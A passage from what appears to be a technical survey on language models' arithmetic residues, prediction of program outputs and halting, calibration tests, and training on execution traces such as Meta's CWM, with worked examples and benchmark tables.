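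Feucht and colleagues searched more widely, but for a different purpose. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations during addition, for every period up to 150. They could reliably recover only 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, so the only primes among them are 2 and 5. The search covered sums of two numbers up to 100, and a model might compute other residues when asked about primes.

The missing residues limit how well a model can judge whether a large number is prime. For random odd numbers near 10^12, checking for divisibility by 5 improves the log score only from the base rate's 0.260 to 0.243. Checking for 3 and 7 as well would bring it to 0.200. A model with only the residues that are easy to read in every system should give any odd number near 10^12 that doesn't end in 5 a 9.0% chance of being prime.

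Llama-3-8B also has the information it needs to check whether a number is divisible by 3. Because 10 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, a long number's residue is the sum of its tokens' residues, modulo 3, however the tokenizer groups the digits. For 8302080, the tokens 830, 208 and 0 have residues of 2, 1 and 0. On a circle with period 3, these correspond to turns of 240°, 120° and 0°, which add up to one full turn, so 3 divides the number. None of these papers tested whether the model combines the residues in this way. To check for 7, the model would have to multiply each token's residue modulo 7 by a factor that depends on the token's position, and its embeddings don't seem to provide those residues.

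### Whether the model uses a readable residue

The circle of months shows that a model can calculate without a pattern that a probe easily finds. *Convergent Evolution* offers some evidence that readable residues help, because a model trained on normal text later learned addition faster than one trained on text with randomised numbers. But randomising the numbers also removed other information about them, so the residues may not have caused the difference.

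Llama-3.1-8B is also bad at using residues when a question asks for them. Feucht and colleagues gave it 1,000 questions of the form "What is (a + b) mod k?", with k from 2 to 100, and its accuracy was low for most values of k. For moduli of 7, 12 and 24, with sums in the same range, it did worse on these questions than on equivalent questions about weekdays, months and hours. A model may therefore have a residue in its embeddings without using it to answer an explicit question about division.

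An intervention could show whether a model uses a residue to judge primes. The tester would choose numbers near 10^12 that are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and train a probe to read their residues modulo 3 from the activations, along with those of some multiples of 3. If the probe works on new numbers, the tester would change the activation while the model answers and record the probability it gives to "prime":

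| Change to the residue modulo 3 | Expected effect if the model uses it |
|---|---|
| From 1 to 0 | The probability falls towards zero |
| From 0 to 1 | The probability rises |
| From 1 to 2 | Little or no change |

The last row is a useful control because neither residue makes the number divisible by 3. If the probability changes as much there as in the first row, the intervention has probably just disrupted the model. A push of the same size in a random direction is another control. The tester should keep the changes within the range that occurs naturally. When Feucht and colleagues steered Llama's sums, they made the circles ten times their usual size, which leaves some doubt about how much the model relies on them in normal use.

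If nothing changes, the model may still use the residue, because later layers can work it out again from the original tokens. The tester can reduce this risk by changing the activations at all of the number's tokens and in several layers, and can also compare the result with the model's ordinary answers. If the model gives multiples of 3 the same probability as other numbers of the same size and last digit, it isn't using the residue to judge primes, even if a probe can easily read it.

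## Testing predictions of program output with and without written steps

Predicting what a program will print can involve any of the calculations discussed so far, one after another. The tester gives a model some code and an input, turns tools off, and asks for the output. The tester has to determine the target credence by running many similar programs or inputs.

### What a reasoner can know without running the code

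The function below does the same calculation as a contest program in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), a study from October 2026:

```
def f(s):
    z = w = total = 0
    for ch in s:
        if ch == "0":
            z, w = 1, z + w
        else:
            z, w = w, z + 1
        total += w
    return total
```

The function reads a string of 0s and 1s and returns the number of substrings that have the value 1 under the logical operation NAND. After each character, z counts the substrings ending there that have the value 0, and w counts those that have the value 1.

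For the input "00110", a reasoner can rule out most answers without following the loop. The output is a whole number no greater than 15, because a string of five characters has 15 stretches. Five of those stretches are single characters. The two 1s count and the three 0s don't, so the output must be between 2 and 12. Giving those 11 numbers equal probability results in a log penalty of 2.40.

Ten strings of five characters contain exactly two 1s. The function returns 8 for two of them, 9 for three, 10 for three and 11 for two, so a reasoner that knows only how many 1s there are should give 9 a credence of 30%. If it also notices that the string ends in 0, six strings remain, and their outputs are 9 once, 10 three times and 11 twice. Its credence in 9 should then fall to 17%, although 9 is the correct output. Its credence in 10 should be 50%, so a model that answers 10 at once has made a reasonable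 guess. Over all ten strings, checking the last character still helps, since it cuts the average penalty from 1.37 to 0.88.

A reasoner can also use invariants, facts that stay true throughout a loop. In this function, z and w always add up to the number of characters read. In other programs, the invariant might be that a variable stays odd or that a string keeps its length.

### Following a loop in writing

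A model can give a traced answer by writing down the variables after each character. The table shows the correct values and the values that result from one mistake.

| Character | Correct z, w | Correct total | z, w with a slip | Total with a slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 2 | 3 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2, 2 | 5 | 1, 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 1, 4 | 9 | 1, 3 | 7 |

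At the third character, the model fails to add 1 to z and writes 1 for w instead of 2. Each later line follows correctly from the one before, but the answer is 7 instead of 9. Checking the invariant would reveal the error immediately, because z and w add up to 2 after three characters. A tester can also find the error by comparing each line with a real run of the program.

In a direct answer, the model has to do all five updates within about one forward pass. A network can shorten some loops by working in parallel. For example, it can add a thousand numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs. But if each step depends on the one before, a long enough loop will need more steps than the network has layers. A model that writes out its steps avoids this limit but has more chances to make a mistake. The October study also runs its program on a string of 1,002 characters. A model that got each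 update right 99.9% of the time would finish that string without a mistake only 37% of the time.

The model might not need to do all those updates, however. The long string is "01" repeated 501 times, and the first few repeats suggest that the total after m repeats is m(m + 1), which gives 501 × 502, or 251,502. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the model followed the loop.

### CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench

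Many later tests of output prediction build on the benchmark *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, January 2024). Gu and colleagues had the model Code Llama 34B write 102,000 short Python functions based on 69 standard operations on strings, lists and dictionaries. They kept only functions that a good programmer should be able to follow in a minute or so without notes, and picked 800 at random, each 3 to 13 lines long. GPT-4 predicted 63% of the outputs correctly when it answered directly and about 82% when it wrote out steps. Written steps did not help Code Llama 13B.

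One function removes any a's from the end of a string and then any e's. For "xxxxaaee" it returns "xxxxaa", because the string still ends in e when the function checks for a's. GPT-4 answered "xxxx", which would be right if the function removed the e's first. This answer looks like a guess based on what such functions usually do.

With written steps, GPT-4 failed in all ten attempts on 54 of the 800 functions. In one case, it repeatedly gave the output for inputs below 1,000 when the input was 6173. On such questions, agreement between repeated samples would make the model look certain even though it was always wrong.

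*What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B got 37.8% of the outputs right when answering directly, and 49.3% after further training on direct output prediction. In *Debugging code world models* (2026), Meta's CWM, a model trained partly on execution traces, scored 85.0%. Strings made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of CWM's wrong answers, perhaps partly because tokens hide individual characters.

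LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, includes a similar task with more complex functions written by people. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this and another benchmark, REval, which also tests predictions of which line runs next and what value a variable has partway through.

### Exact outputs and intermediate values

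The October 2026 study takes 318 of its 400 cases from LiveCodeBench's hard problems. The rest come from other contests, textbook algorithms and a software library routine. Each case has four questions. Two ask for the output, one for an input that leads to a short run and one for an input that leads to a longer run. The other two use the longer run and ask for the values of several variables, either partway through a loop or just after it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the three models tested with reasoning both on and off.

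| Model | Reasoning | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Minimal | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | High | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

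Across all four questions, reasoning raised accuracy by 50 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 55 for DeepSeek and 33 for Qwen. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol may understate the effect because its lowest setting still allows minimal reasoning.

Some of the correct direct answers were probably lucky guesses. Contest programs often print something short, such as "Yes" or a small number, which a model can guess without following the code. A model is unlikely to guess the values of several variables at once, and the two models with reasoning off almost never got those right. Comparing answers for the same Python program on a shorter and a longer run also suggests guessing. With high reasoning, 339 answers were right on the shorter run but wrong on the longer one, and only 26 were the reverse. With minimal or no reasoning, the counts were much closer, at 189 and 121, as one would expect if many answers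 were guesses.

The results do not show that length itself causes the errors, because a longer run can also involve different branches, larger numbers and a longer output. Once the researchers adjusted for model and question type, neither run length nor the amount of data handled clearly predicted errors. The library routine was by far the hardest program. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of 120 questions about it correctly, and every other model and setting scored zero.

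### What a single forward pass computes

In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined the activations of 16 open models while the models predicted the single-digit outputs of short Python programs. After each layer, the researchers used a probe to check whether the correct digit could be read from the activation. They also copied the activation into a second run, whose prompt contained the question but not the code, to see whether the model's remaining layers would produce the digit.

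In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the digit was readable on average 10.7 layers before the model could use it, a gap of more than a third of the network's depth. When programs had four arithmetic steps instead of two, the share in which the digit became usable and remained the model's answer fell from 42.6% to 12.6%. In 47.5% of the four-step programs, the correct digit became usable but the model gave a different answer. With three levels of nested function calls instead of one, success fell from 61.1% to 2.5%, but here the main problem was that the digit never became usable, which happened in about 60% of programs.

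With ten possible digits and 28 layers, either test could find the correct digit at some layer by luck. The main results held when the researchers required the correct digit at two or three layers in a row, but this only partly rules out luck, because neighbouring layers have similar activations. The researchers got better evidence by intervening in cases where the model had lost a usable digit. Restoring the earlier activation at a later layer corrected 47.8% of the answers. A wrong direct answer therefore doesn't always mean that the network failed to do the calculation.

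Chen and colleagues also compared loops with programs that wrote out every repetition as a separate statement. The correct digit became usable less often in the written-out version, even though the calculation was identical, so the form of the code was a surface cue.

### Finding an input from a path

In *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a reverse task. They gave models a record of the lines a Python program had run and the branches it had taken, and asked for an input that would produce exactly that path. The test had 509 paths through 210 contest solutions, with an average of 103 branch statements per path.

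DeepSeek-V3 found a correct input for 34.8% of the paths, and its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, did so for 64.4%. Qwen3-235B scored 45.6%, and its reasoning version scored 65.0%. These gaps are smaller than those in the October study, but the ordinary models sometimes included explanations in their replies, so not all of their answers were direct.

Reasoning models had no clear advantage over non-reasoning models on paths with fewer than 10 branches. They did much better on paths with 10 to 50 branches, but above 50 the accuracy of both groups was usually below 40%. When the researchers removed the loop counters and the labels showing whether each condition was true from the record, every model scored below 25%, even though the next line usually shows which branch the program took.

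### Changing what the symbols mean

A model might predict outputs by recognising familiar code instead of applying the language's rules. Researchers can test for this by changing the rules. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models programs in a small C-like language, along with its formal rules, and asked for the final values of the variables. One version swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that + meant subtraction and − meant addition. Another replaced the operators and keywords with rare symbols from an ancient script. The table shows the percentage of the 162 simplest programs that each model got right.

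| Model | Ordinary symbols, no rules given | Ordinary symbols, rules given | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, direct | 32 | 29 | 4 | 12 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, traced | 75 | 75 | 3 | 56 |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 31 | 26 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, traced | 68 | 78 | 2 | 38 |
| GPT-5-mini, reasoning | 100 | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 93 | 100 | 97 | 94 |

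With ordinary symbols and no rules, written steps raised accuracy by 31 to 43 points in the four models tested with and without them. They gave no such gain when the symbols' meanings were swapped. The models followed formal rules much better when the symbols were new, and in a separate multiple-choice test most matched each rule to its description almost perfectly. They therefore seem to have understood the rules but kept using + for addition.

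Gemini 2.5 Pro was the clearest exception, but only on short programs. On much longer, randomly generated programs, its accuracy fell from 69% with ordinary rules to 26% with swapped ones.

In a follow-up study, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) found that new symbols were harder for models than swapped meanings, the opposite of the earlier result. They asked models only whether a program would run without an error and, if not, which rule it broke. They made five faulty copies of each of 491 working programs, with errors such as dividing by zero or using "break" outside a loop. On the simplest programs, swapped meanings lowered accuracy by a median of 19 points, and new symbols by 32. Under one set of ordinary rules, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 70% without written steps and 99% with them. Its scores were 57%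 and 81% with swapped meanings, and 39% and 72% with new symbols.

The type of question probably explains much of the difference. The swap exchanges multiplication and division but leaves "break", "continue" and the remainder operator unchanged. A model that ignored the swap could still recognise four of the five faults. It would miss only division by zero, which now looks like multiplication by zero, and would score about 83% if it made no other mistakes. The three strongest models scored 71% to 81%, so their results are compatible with ignoring the swap. The new symbols also replaced "break" and "continue", so models could not rely on the familiar meanings of those words.

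### When a familiar meaning is a good bet

Relying on familiar meanings is usually sensible. In almost all code, + means addition, so a reasoner with little time will be right more often if it assumes this. It might even doubt a prompt that redefines +, since prompts can contain mistakes.

But a clear statement of the rule should outweigh this prior. Suppose a reasoner thinks that + means subtraction in one program out of a thousand, and that a prompt is 10,000 times as likely to state this rule when it applies as when it doesn't. After reading the rule, the reasoner should be 91% sure that it applies.

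The model might still lack the time to apply the rule throughout a long program. It should then be unsure of the output, because the familiar reading now gives the right answer only by coincidence. A model with a sensible prior should therefore be confident in the familiar answer before the prompt states the rule, and afterwards should either give the new answer or be uncertain. If it stays confident in the familiar answer, it is failing to follow the rule.

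Token probabilities can show whether a model is uncertain or is still using the usual meaning of a symbol that the prompt has redefined, which accuracy alone cannot show. If the prompt defines + as subtraction, the tester can ask for 7 + 2 and compare the probabilities of 5 and 9, then repeat the question without the rule. Asking separately what + means shows whether the model has understood the rule.

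### Whether a program halts

No method can predict what every program will do. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. If such a program existed, a programmer could write a second program that used the first to predict its own behavior and then did the opposite, making the prediction wrong. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs do, such as whether they ever print a 7.

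These theorems show that no method is always right, but a reasoner can still be right about most of the programs that people write. CRUXEval avoids the problem by including only functions that finish within two seconds. For other programs, a run can prove that the program halts, but a program that has not halted yet may still do so. If most programs that halt do so early, a reasoner watching one run should gradually become more confident that it will never halt.

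In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether each of 2,328 C programs halts on every input. The programs came from a contest for program-checking software, and 65.6% of them do halt on every input. The models could answer yes, no or "unknown".

The contest's scoring makes these answers a rough measure of credence. A correct "halts" earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32, so a model should give that answer only if its credence is above 32/34, or 94%. A correct "runs forever" earns 1 point if the model also supplies a valid description of an endless run, and a wrong one loses 16. The threshold is again 94%, or higher if the description may be invalid. A reasoner that knows only the base rate should therefore always answer "unknown". If it always answered "halts", it would lose 9.7 points per program on average.

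With one answer per program, GPT-4o, the only model tested without extended reasoning, scored −5,145 points, and Qwen3-32B scored 225. The researchers then sampled ten answers per program and recorded "unknown" unless all ten agreed. This raised GPT-4o's score to 546 and Qwen's to 2,895. GPT-5 scored 3,520, which would have placed it second in the 2025 contest.

Qwen's samples disagreed on 23% of the programs, and its large gain shows that many of the errors that lowered its score were among them. Agreement among its samples is therefore some evidence that its answer is right. GPT-5's samples disagreed on only 3%, which Sultan and colleagues take as a sign of better calibration. But a model can be consistently wrong, as GPT-4 was on some of the CRUXEval functions, so agreement alone does not show that a model is well calibrated.

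### A test of calibration on outputs and halting

Research on models' confidence about code has mostly studied code that models write. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) studies whether generated code is secure, and notes that most earlier work covers general tasks or whether the code functions correctly. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) examines code that models revise. Nobody appears to have compared the probabilities a model assigns to a program's output, or to whether the program halts, with target credences.

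A family of tiny programs would allow both comparisons. Each program contains a list of ten random digits and a starting value x from 1 to 9. It repeatedly replaces x with the entry at position x, counting from 0. The output version makes a fixed number of replacements and prints x. The halting version continues until x is 0.

For example, take the list 3, 7, 7, 1, 0, 4, 9, 2, 5, 6. If x starts at 8, it becomes 5, then 4, then 0, and the program halts. If x starts at 1, it becomes 7, then 2, then 7 again, so the program never halts. Every such program either reaches 0 or repeats a value within nine replacements, so the tester can always find the right answer.

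With random lists, 29.6% of the programs halt. A program can halt only if 0 appears after the first entry, because otherwise x can never reach 0. If 0 does appear there, the credence that the program halts should rise to 48%.

| Forecaster | Probability of halting | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing | 50% every time | 0.693 |
| Knows the base rate | 29.6% every time | 0.607 |
| Checks whether 0 appears after the first entry | 0% or 48% | 0.424 |
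| Follows x to the end | 0% or 100% | 0 |

In the output version, a reasoner that cannot track the value of x should give each digit a probability equal to its share of the list. For one or two replacements, this reduces the average penalty from 2.303 to 1.77. The tester would ask for direct answers after one replacement, two replacements and so on, and record the token probabilities of the ten digits. As the number of replacements grows, a well-calibrated model should move from near certainty towards the digits' shares of the list.

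For traced answers, the tester would use more replacements, have the model write the value of x after each one, and then ask it how likely its final answer is to be right. If the model makes each replacement correctly 99% of the time, it should be about 82% confident after 20 replacements, or slightly more, because a wrong value can still lead to the right final answer.

The same programs can test whether a model follows an unfamiliar rule if the tester states that positions count from the right-hand end of the list. In the example, one replacement from 8 then gives 7, whereas the usual rule gives 5. A model that follows the new rule should favour 7, and one that cannot apply it before answering should spread its probability over the digits in the list. A model that still puts most of its probability on 5 is using the familiar rule.

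## Training models on records of program execution

Most of the code in a language model's training text comes without any record of what happens when it runs. Developers can supply that record by running programs and training the model on the execution traces. Take this short function:

```
def f(x):
    y = x * 3
    x = y - 4
    return x + y
```

To make training text from the call f(5), a developer runs it under a tracer, a tool that stops at each line and records the variables. The result might look like this:

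```
x = 5             line: y = x * 3
x = .., y = 15    line: x = y - 4
x = 11, y = ..    line: return x + y
returned: 26
```

Each row of the record gives the variables just before a line runs, and two dots mark a value that has not changed. The developer puts the record after the source code and trains the model to predict it token by token. Training then penalises each wrong value separately. With only the code and the answer, it would penalise only errors in the answer, 26. The model also has to predict which line runs next, which exposes it to how branches and loops behave.

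### From Learning to Execute to CodeI/O

The first attempts trained models to predict a program's output without intermediate steps. In *Learning to Execute* (2014), Wojciech Zaremba and Ilya Sutskever did this with an LSTM and short synthetic programs. In 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained language models to write the variables after each line in a "scratchpad" before giving the output, which worked better than predicting the output directly. CodeExecutor (2023) was trained to write complete traces, with more examples made by automatically altering existing programs.

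Two systems from 2024 changed the form of the execution record. NExT put variable values in comments beside the code and used them to help models explain and repair bugs. SemCoder described each step in prose. CodeI/O (2025) trained models to reason in ordinary language from a function's input to its output, or from an output back to a possible input, without a line-by-line record.

### What to record

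*What I cannot execute, I do not understand* compares several formats for execution records by training Llama 3.1 8B on runs of about 300,000 Python functions, then testing it on CRUXEval, a set of 800 short functions.

| What the model writes | Average steps | Outputs right |
|---|---|---|
| Only the output | 1 | 49.3% |
| All variables after each line | 10.8 lines | 78.7% |
| Only the variables that changed | 11.8 lines | 79.7% |
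| Current state, one line at a time | 8.3 lines | 73.3% |
| Current state, one instruction at a time | 38.8 instructions | 73.5% |
| Current state, jumping up to ten lines | 2.9 jumps | 60.8% |

In the last three formats, the model reads only the current state, so that state must include details that earlier states would otherwise supply. For example, if a loop goes through the letters a, b, a, the value "a" doesn't show whether the loop is on its first or third pass, so the tracer adds a counter.

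Discarding the history lowers accuracy on short functions but makes long runs possible. The researchers report successes on runs of up to 14,000 steps, and jumping ahead could reduce such a run to about 1,500 predictions.

Smaller steps are easier to predict, but there are more of them. The model predicted 96.3% of individual states correctly when it moved one line at a time. If errors were independent, it would finish 8.3 lines without a mistake 73% of the time, which is almost exactly its final score. Moving one instruction of Python's internal code at a time raised the accuracy per step to 98.8%, but there were nearly five times as many steps and the final score barely changed.

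In *Do Code Semantics Help?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) wrote the same bug-repair examples in several formats. The training text was 12.5 million tokens without traces, 19.6 million with NExT's comments, 23.8 million with CodeExecutor's lists of values and 32.0 million with SemCoder's prose. Listing only the changed values still took 23.3 million.

A prose explanation of a trace can skip its repetitive parts, but another model usually has to write it and may make mistakes. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), a Qwen model turned traces into explanations. The researchers discarded any explanation that ended in the wrong output, which left about 80 million for general Python functions. This check would miss an explanation that contained a wrong step but ended in the right output.

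Other recent projects record only selected points:

- *CodeAlchemy* (2026) adds 15 to 25 recording points to each file, for events such as a branch or a function's return. About 75% of the files then dropped out because their traces were empty or inconsistent.
- In *StepCodeReasoner* (2026), a language model inserts print statements into a program. The model in training has to reason about each one and then predict the value it prints.
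- *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) lets the user choose the next point with a debugger's commands, such as stepping into a function or running to a marked line.

Recording fewer points shortens the text, but the model has to do more calculation between them.

### Meta's Code World Model

The largest published experiment with traces is Meta's Code World Model, or CWM, a model with 32 billion parameters that Meta released for research in September 2025. According to its paper, *CWM* (2025), the trace data came from four sources:

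- more than 120 million Python functions, with inputs that a language model or a random generator supplied;
- 70,000 runs of solutions to programming contests, including wrong solutions;
- tests from more than 21,000 builds of real software projects, including some older versions;
- about 75 million prose descriptions of runs, which a Qwen model wrote from the traces.

CWM first trained on 8 trillion tokens of general text and code, then on 5 trillion more in a stage the paper calls mid-training. Two new kinds of data, traces and records of software agents fixing bugs, made up 30% of this second stage. The model then trained on 100 billion tokens of example replies, and finally through reinforcement learning on contest problems, mathematics and software repair. The rewards for reinforcement learning depended on the final result, such as passing a set of tests.

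The traces look much like the example above, with special markers for a new line, a function call, a return and an error. At test time, CWM can write a full trace, reason in prose or answer directly. The table gives its CRUXEval scores before and after reinforcement learning.

| How CWM answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, after a few solved examples | 67.8% | 66.6% |
| Directly, in the trace format | 59.1% | 58.1% |
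| With a full trace | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| With reasoning in prose | 83.3% | 94.3% |

Full traces scored highest before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then raised the score for prose by 11 points and left the others almost unchanged. CWM's best result therefore depends heavily on training that did not reward trace prediction. The traces were shorter, though, averaging 497 tokens compared with 1,164 for prose.

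The two methods also fail on different questions. In one of the paper's examples, a function repeatedly inserts items into a list while looping over its positions. CWM kept track of the changing list when it wrote a trace, but when it reasoned in prose, it mistook the item at position 3 for a 3 instead of a 1 on the fourth pass.

In another example, the sequence is "hosu", the value is "o", and the first line sets `i` to `max(sequence.index(value) - len(sequence) // 3, 0)`. The "o" is at index 1 and a third of the length rounds down to 1, so `i` should be 0. The trace gave `i` as 1 and the function's output as "osu". The prose reasoning evaluated the line in parts and gave the correct output, "hosu".

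### What the traces contribute

Models without this training are poor at exact simulation. GPT-4 wrote a completely correct trace for only 15% of the programs in one set, according to *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs* (2025). Thimmaiah and colleagues also asked models for full traces, under supplied rules, and the best model got 35% right. Training raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at predicting a program's state after a single line from 10.6% to 96.3%.

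Meta trained several 8-billion-parameter models on the same 6 trillion tokens and then on different mixtures of 1 trillion more, so the amount of training could not explain differences in their scores. Adding traces to a mixture that already included records of code changes raised CRUXEval output prediction from 44.6% to 73.9%. On the reverse task, finding an input that gives a stated output, the score rose from 45.8% to 51.5%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the score barely changed, from 18.6% to 18.4%.

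Practice at similar questions might explain part of the gain. Most of Meta's traces come from single Python functions with an input and a return value, like the questions in CRUXEval. Training on outputs alone also raised Llama's score, by 11.5 points. A better control would train one model on the full traces and another on the same functions, inputs and outputs without the intermediate states.

It is also unclear how much training on traces improves direct answers. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.9%, while the much larger CWM scored 66.6% when answering directly, so the two tests probably used different prompts. Elsewhere, the paper reports 83.4% for CWM with its reasoning mode off, compared with 72.5% for Qwen3-32B, but does not explain the difference between CWM's two scores. Some of these tests may have let the models write steps outside the reasoning mode. Testing whether trace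 training improves direct answers would require limiting every reply to the program's output.

Wang and colleagues found almost no benefit from traces. They trained three models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters, first on bug repairs, with or without traces as explanations, and then on other coding tasks. Across five trace formats and three models, CRUXEval output scores with traces differed from those without by −2.4 to +4.0 points, and by 0.1 on average. A score on 800 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The trace versions did little better on average despite having more training text. Adding traces to the prompt when a model was writing code also did not help in more than half of the comparisons.

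These results are compatible with Meta's. Wang and colleagues trained on tens of millions of tokens, far fewer than Meta, and used traces to explain repairs, whereas Meta trained its models to predict the program states themselves. Training on traces seems to help models predict what short functions return, but the evidence that it helps them write or repair code is much weaker. *Debugging code world models* also cites a study in which training on traced versions of human-written functions made performance worse.

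### Confidence in a predicted state

A model trained on traces might also learn which of its predictions are likely to be wrong. In *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, the model was less accurate and gave lower probabilities to the correct states when it had to jump further ahead in the execution. The paper presents this as a sign of calibration. The result shows that confidence and accuracy fell together, but not that states given a 70% probability are correct 70% of the time.

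The model's choice of jumps shows a limit to this judgement. When it followed its most confident predictions, it reached the right output for 60.8% of functions. A search that could check each state against the real run found a correct route for 70.3%. So for at least 9.5% of functions, the model's own predictions included a correct route, but it chose a wrong one.

Deciding whether a program halts takes more than a trace. Meta tested models on this task with 230 small Python programs, half of which halt on every input. To score a point on the others, a model had to supply an input that kept the program running for more than five seconds. A model that always answered "halts" would score 50%.

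| Model | Direct answer | Prompted to write steps | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWM | 37% | 55% | 94% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49% | 68% | 94% |

Qwen3-32B was trained without Meta's trace data but did as well as CWM or better in every mode. So trace training gave CWM no visible advantage on this test, which recorded the models' answers but not their confidence.

As with other written reasoning, the probability of the final token in a traced answer is a poor guide to CWM's confidence. The probabilities of the values in the trace are more informative. If a model writes 30 values and gives each a probability of 99%, the product of those probabilities is 74%, which estimates the chance that the whole trace is right. The chance of a correct output can be somewhat higher, because some wrong values do not affect the output.

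### Long runs, strings and difficult lines

Long loops produce long traces. On CRUXEval, each step in CWM's traces averaged about 12 tokens for the variables and 11 for the line of code, so a limit of 8,000 tokens allows roughly 350 lines. The October 2026 study's version of the NAND program executes about 6,000 lines on its 1,002-character input, which would take about 138,000 tokens to trace. To have an even chance of finishing that trace without an error, a model would need about a 99.99% chance of getting each line right.

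In *Debugging code world models*, CWM reached its 8,000-token limit on 0.8% of CRUXEval questions and 4.1% of questions from HumanEval, another collection of short functions. CWM's training data may add to the difficulty, because Meta left out contest runs with more than 10,000 recorded lines.

CWM can also trace the wrong line of a program. The same paper tests it on programs that repeatedly rearrange the values of five variables. Its accuracy collapsed after more than 64 rearrangements, even though its trace included the value of every variable after each line. Most failures began when CWM wrote the wrong next line. When the test supplied the correct line each time, CWM was still 90% accurate after 128 rearrangements, or about 99.9% per step.

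Strings cause errors even in short programs. On chains of five operations on numbers, lists and other non-string data, CWM was always right, though there were only ten chains of each kind. The string chains used 15 functions that CWM got right 95.3% of the time individually. If errors were independent, CWM would get a chain of five right 79% of the time, but it got only 25% right.

Tokenization is a likely cause of errors on chained string operations. One string function splits text at a separator. The separator "-." is a single token on its own, but the tokenizer splits "a-.-.b" into "a", "-", ".-", "." and "b", so the separator's token never appears. Each operation on a string can change its tokens in this way, which may explain why accuracy falls so quickly as the chain grows.

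Even with a trace, the model also has to work out the result of each line itself. The tracer in *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* does not follow calls into imported libraries, so the model has to predict their results in one step. Similarly, if a line multiplies two large numbers, the model has to give the product without written working, as it does when it answers an arithmetic question directly.

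Splitting difficult lines so that their intermediate values appear in the trace can help. *Debugging code world models* rewrote the programs that CWM had got wrong in this way, and the CRUXEval score rose from 85.0% to 90.4%. Some of this gain may come from giving CWM a second attempt, since the programs it had already got right were not retested. The rewriting also makes traces longer, so more of them exceed the token limit.

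### Whether the trace produced the answer

A correct answer after a trace does not prove that the model used the trace. When Llama wrote all the variables after each line, 78.7% of its runs had the right output, and 75.5% had both the right output and correct steps. About 4% of its right answers therefore followed a trace with an error. Some of those errors may have been harmless, but in other cases the model may have worked out the answer directly from the code.

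CWM's mistakes provide some evidence that it uses what it has written. In one example, the variables a, b and c have the values 6, 8 and 6, and the next line of the program changes them to 8, 6 and 6. CWM instead wrote a line that sets a, b and c to the old values of c, a and b. It then gave the new values as 6, 6 and 8, which is correct for the line it had written but wrong for the program.

A tester can create such cases by changing a value partway through a trace and letting the model continue. In the trace of f(5), for example, the tester could replace 15 with 18. A model that works from the trace should give x as 14 and the output as 32. If it gives x as 14 but still answers 26, it did not get the output from the altered trace. If it changes 18 back to 15, it has checked the trace against the code, and the tester should count those corrections separately.

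The test needs two controls. One is to change a value that no later line uses, which should not change the output. The other is to ask for the output without a trace. If the model already gives 26 a high probability then, it did not need the trace for this function, and the tester should choose programs whose outputs the model cannot predict without one.
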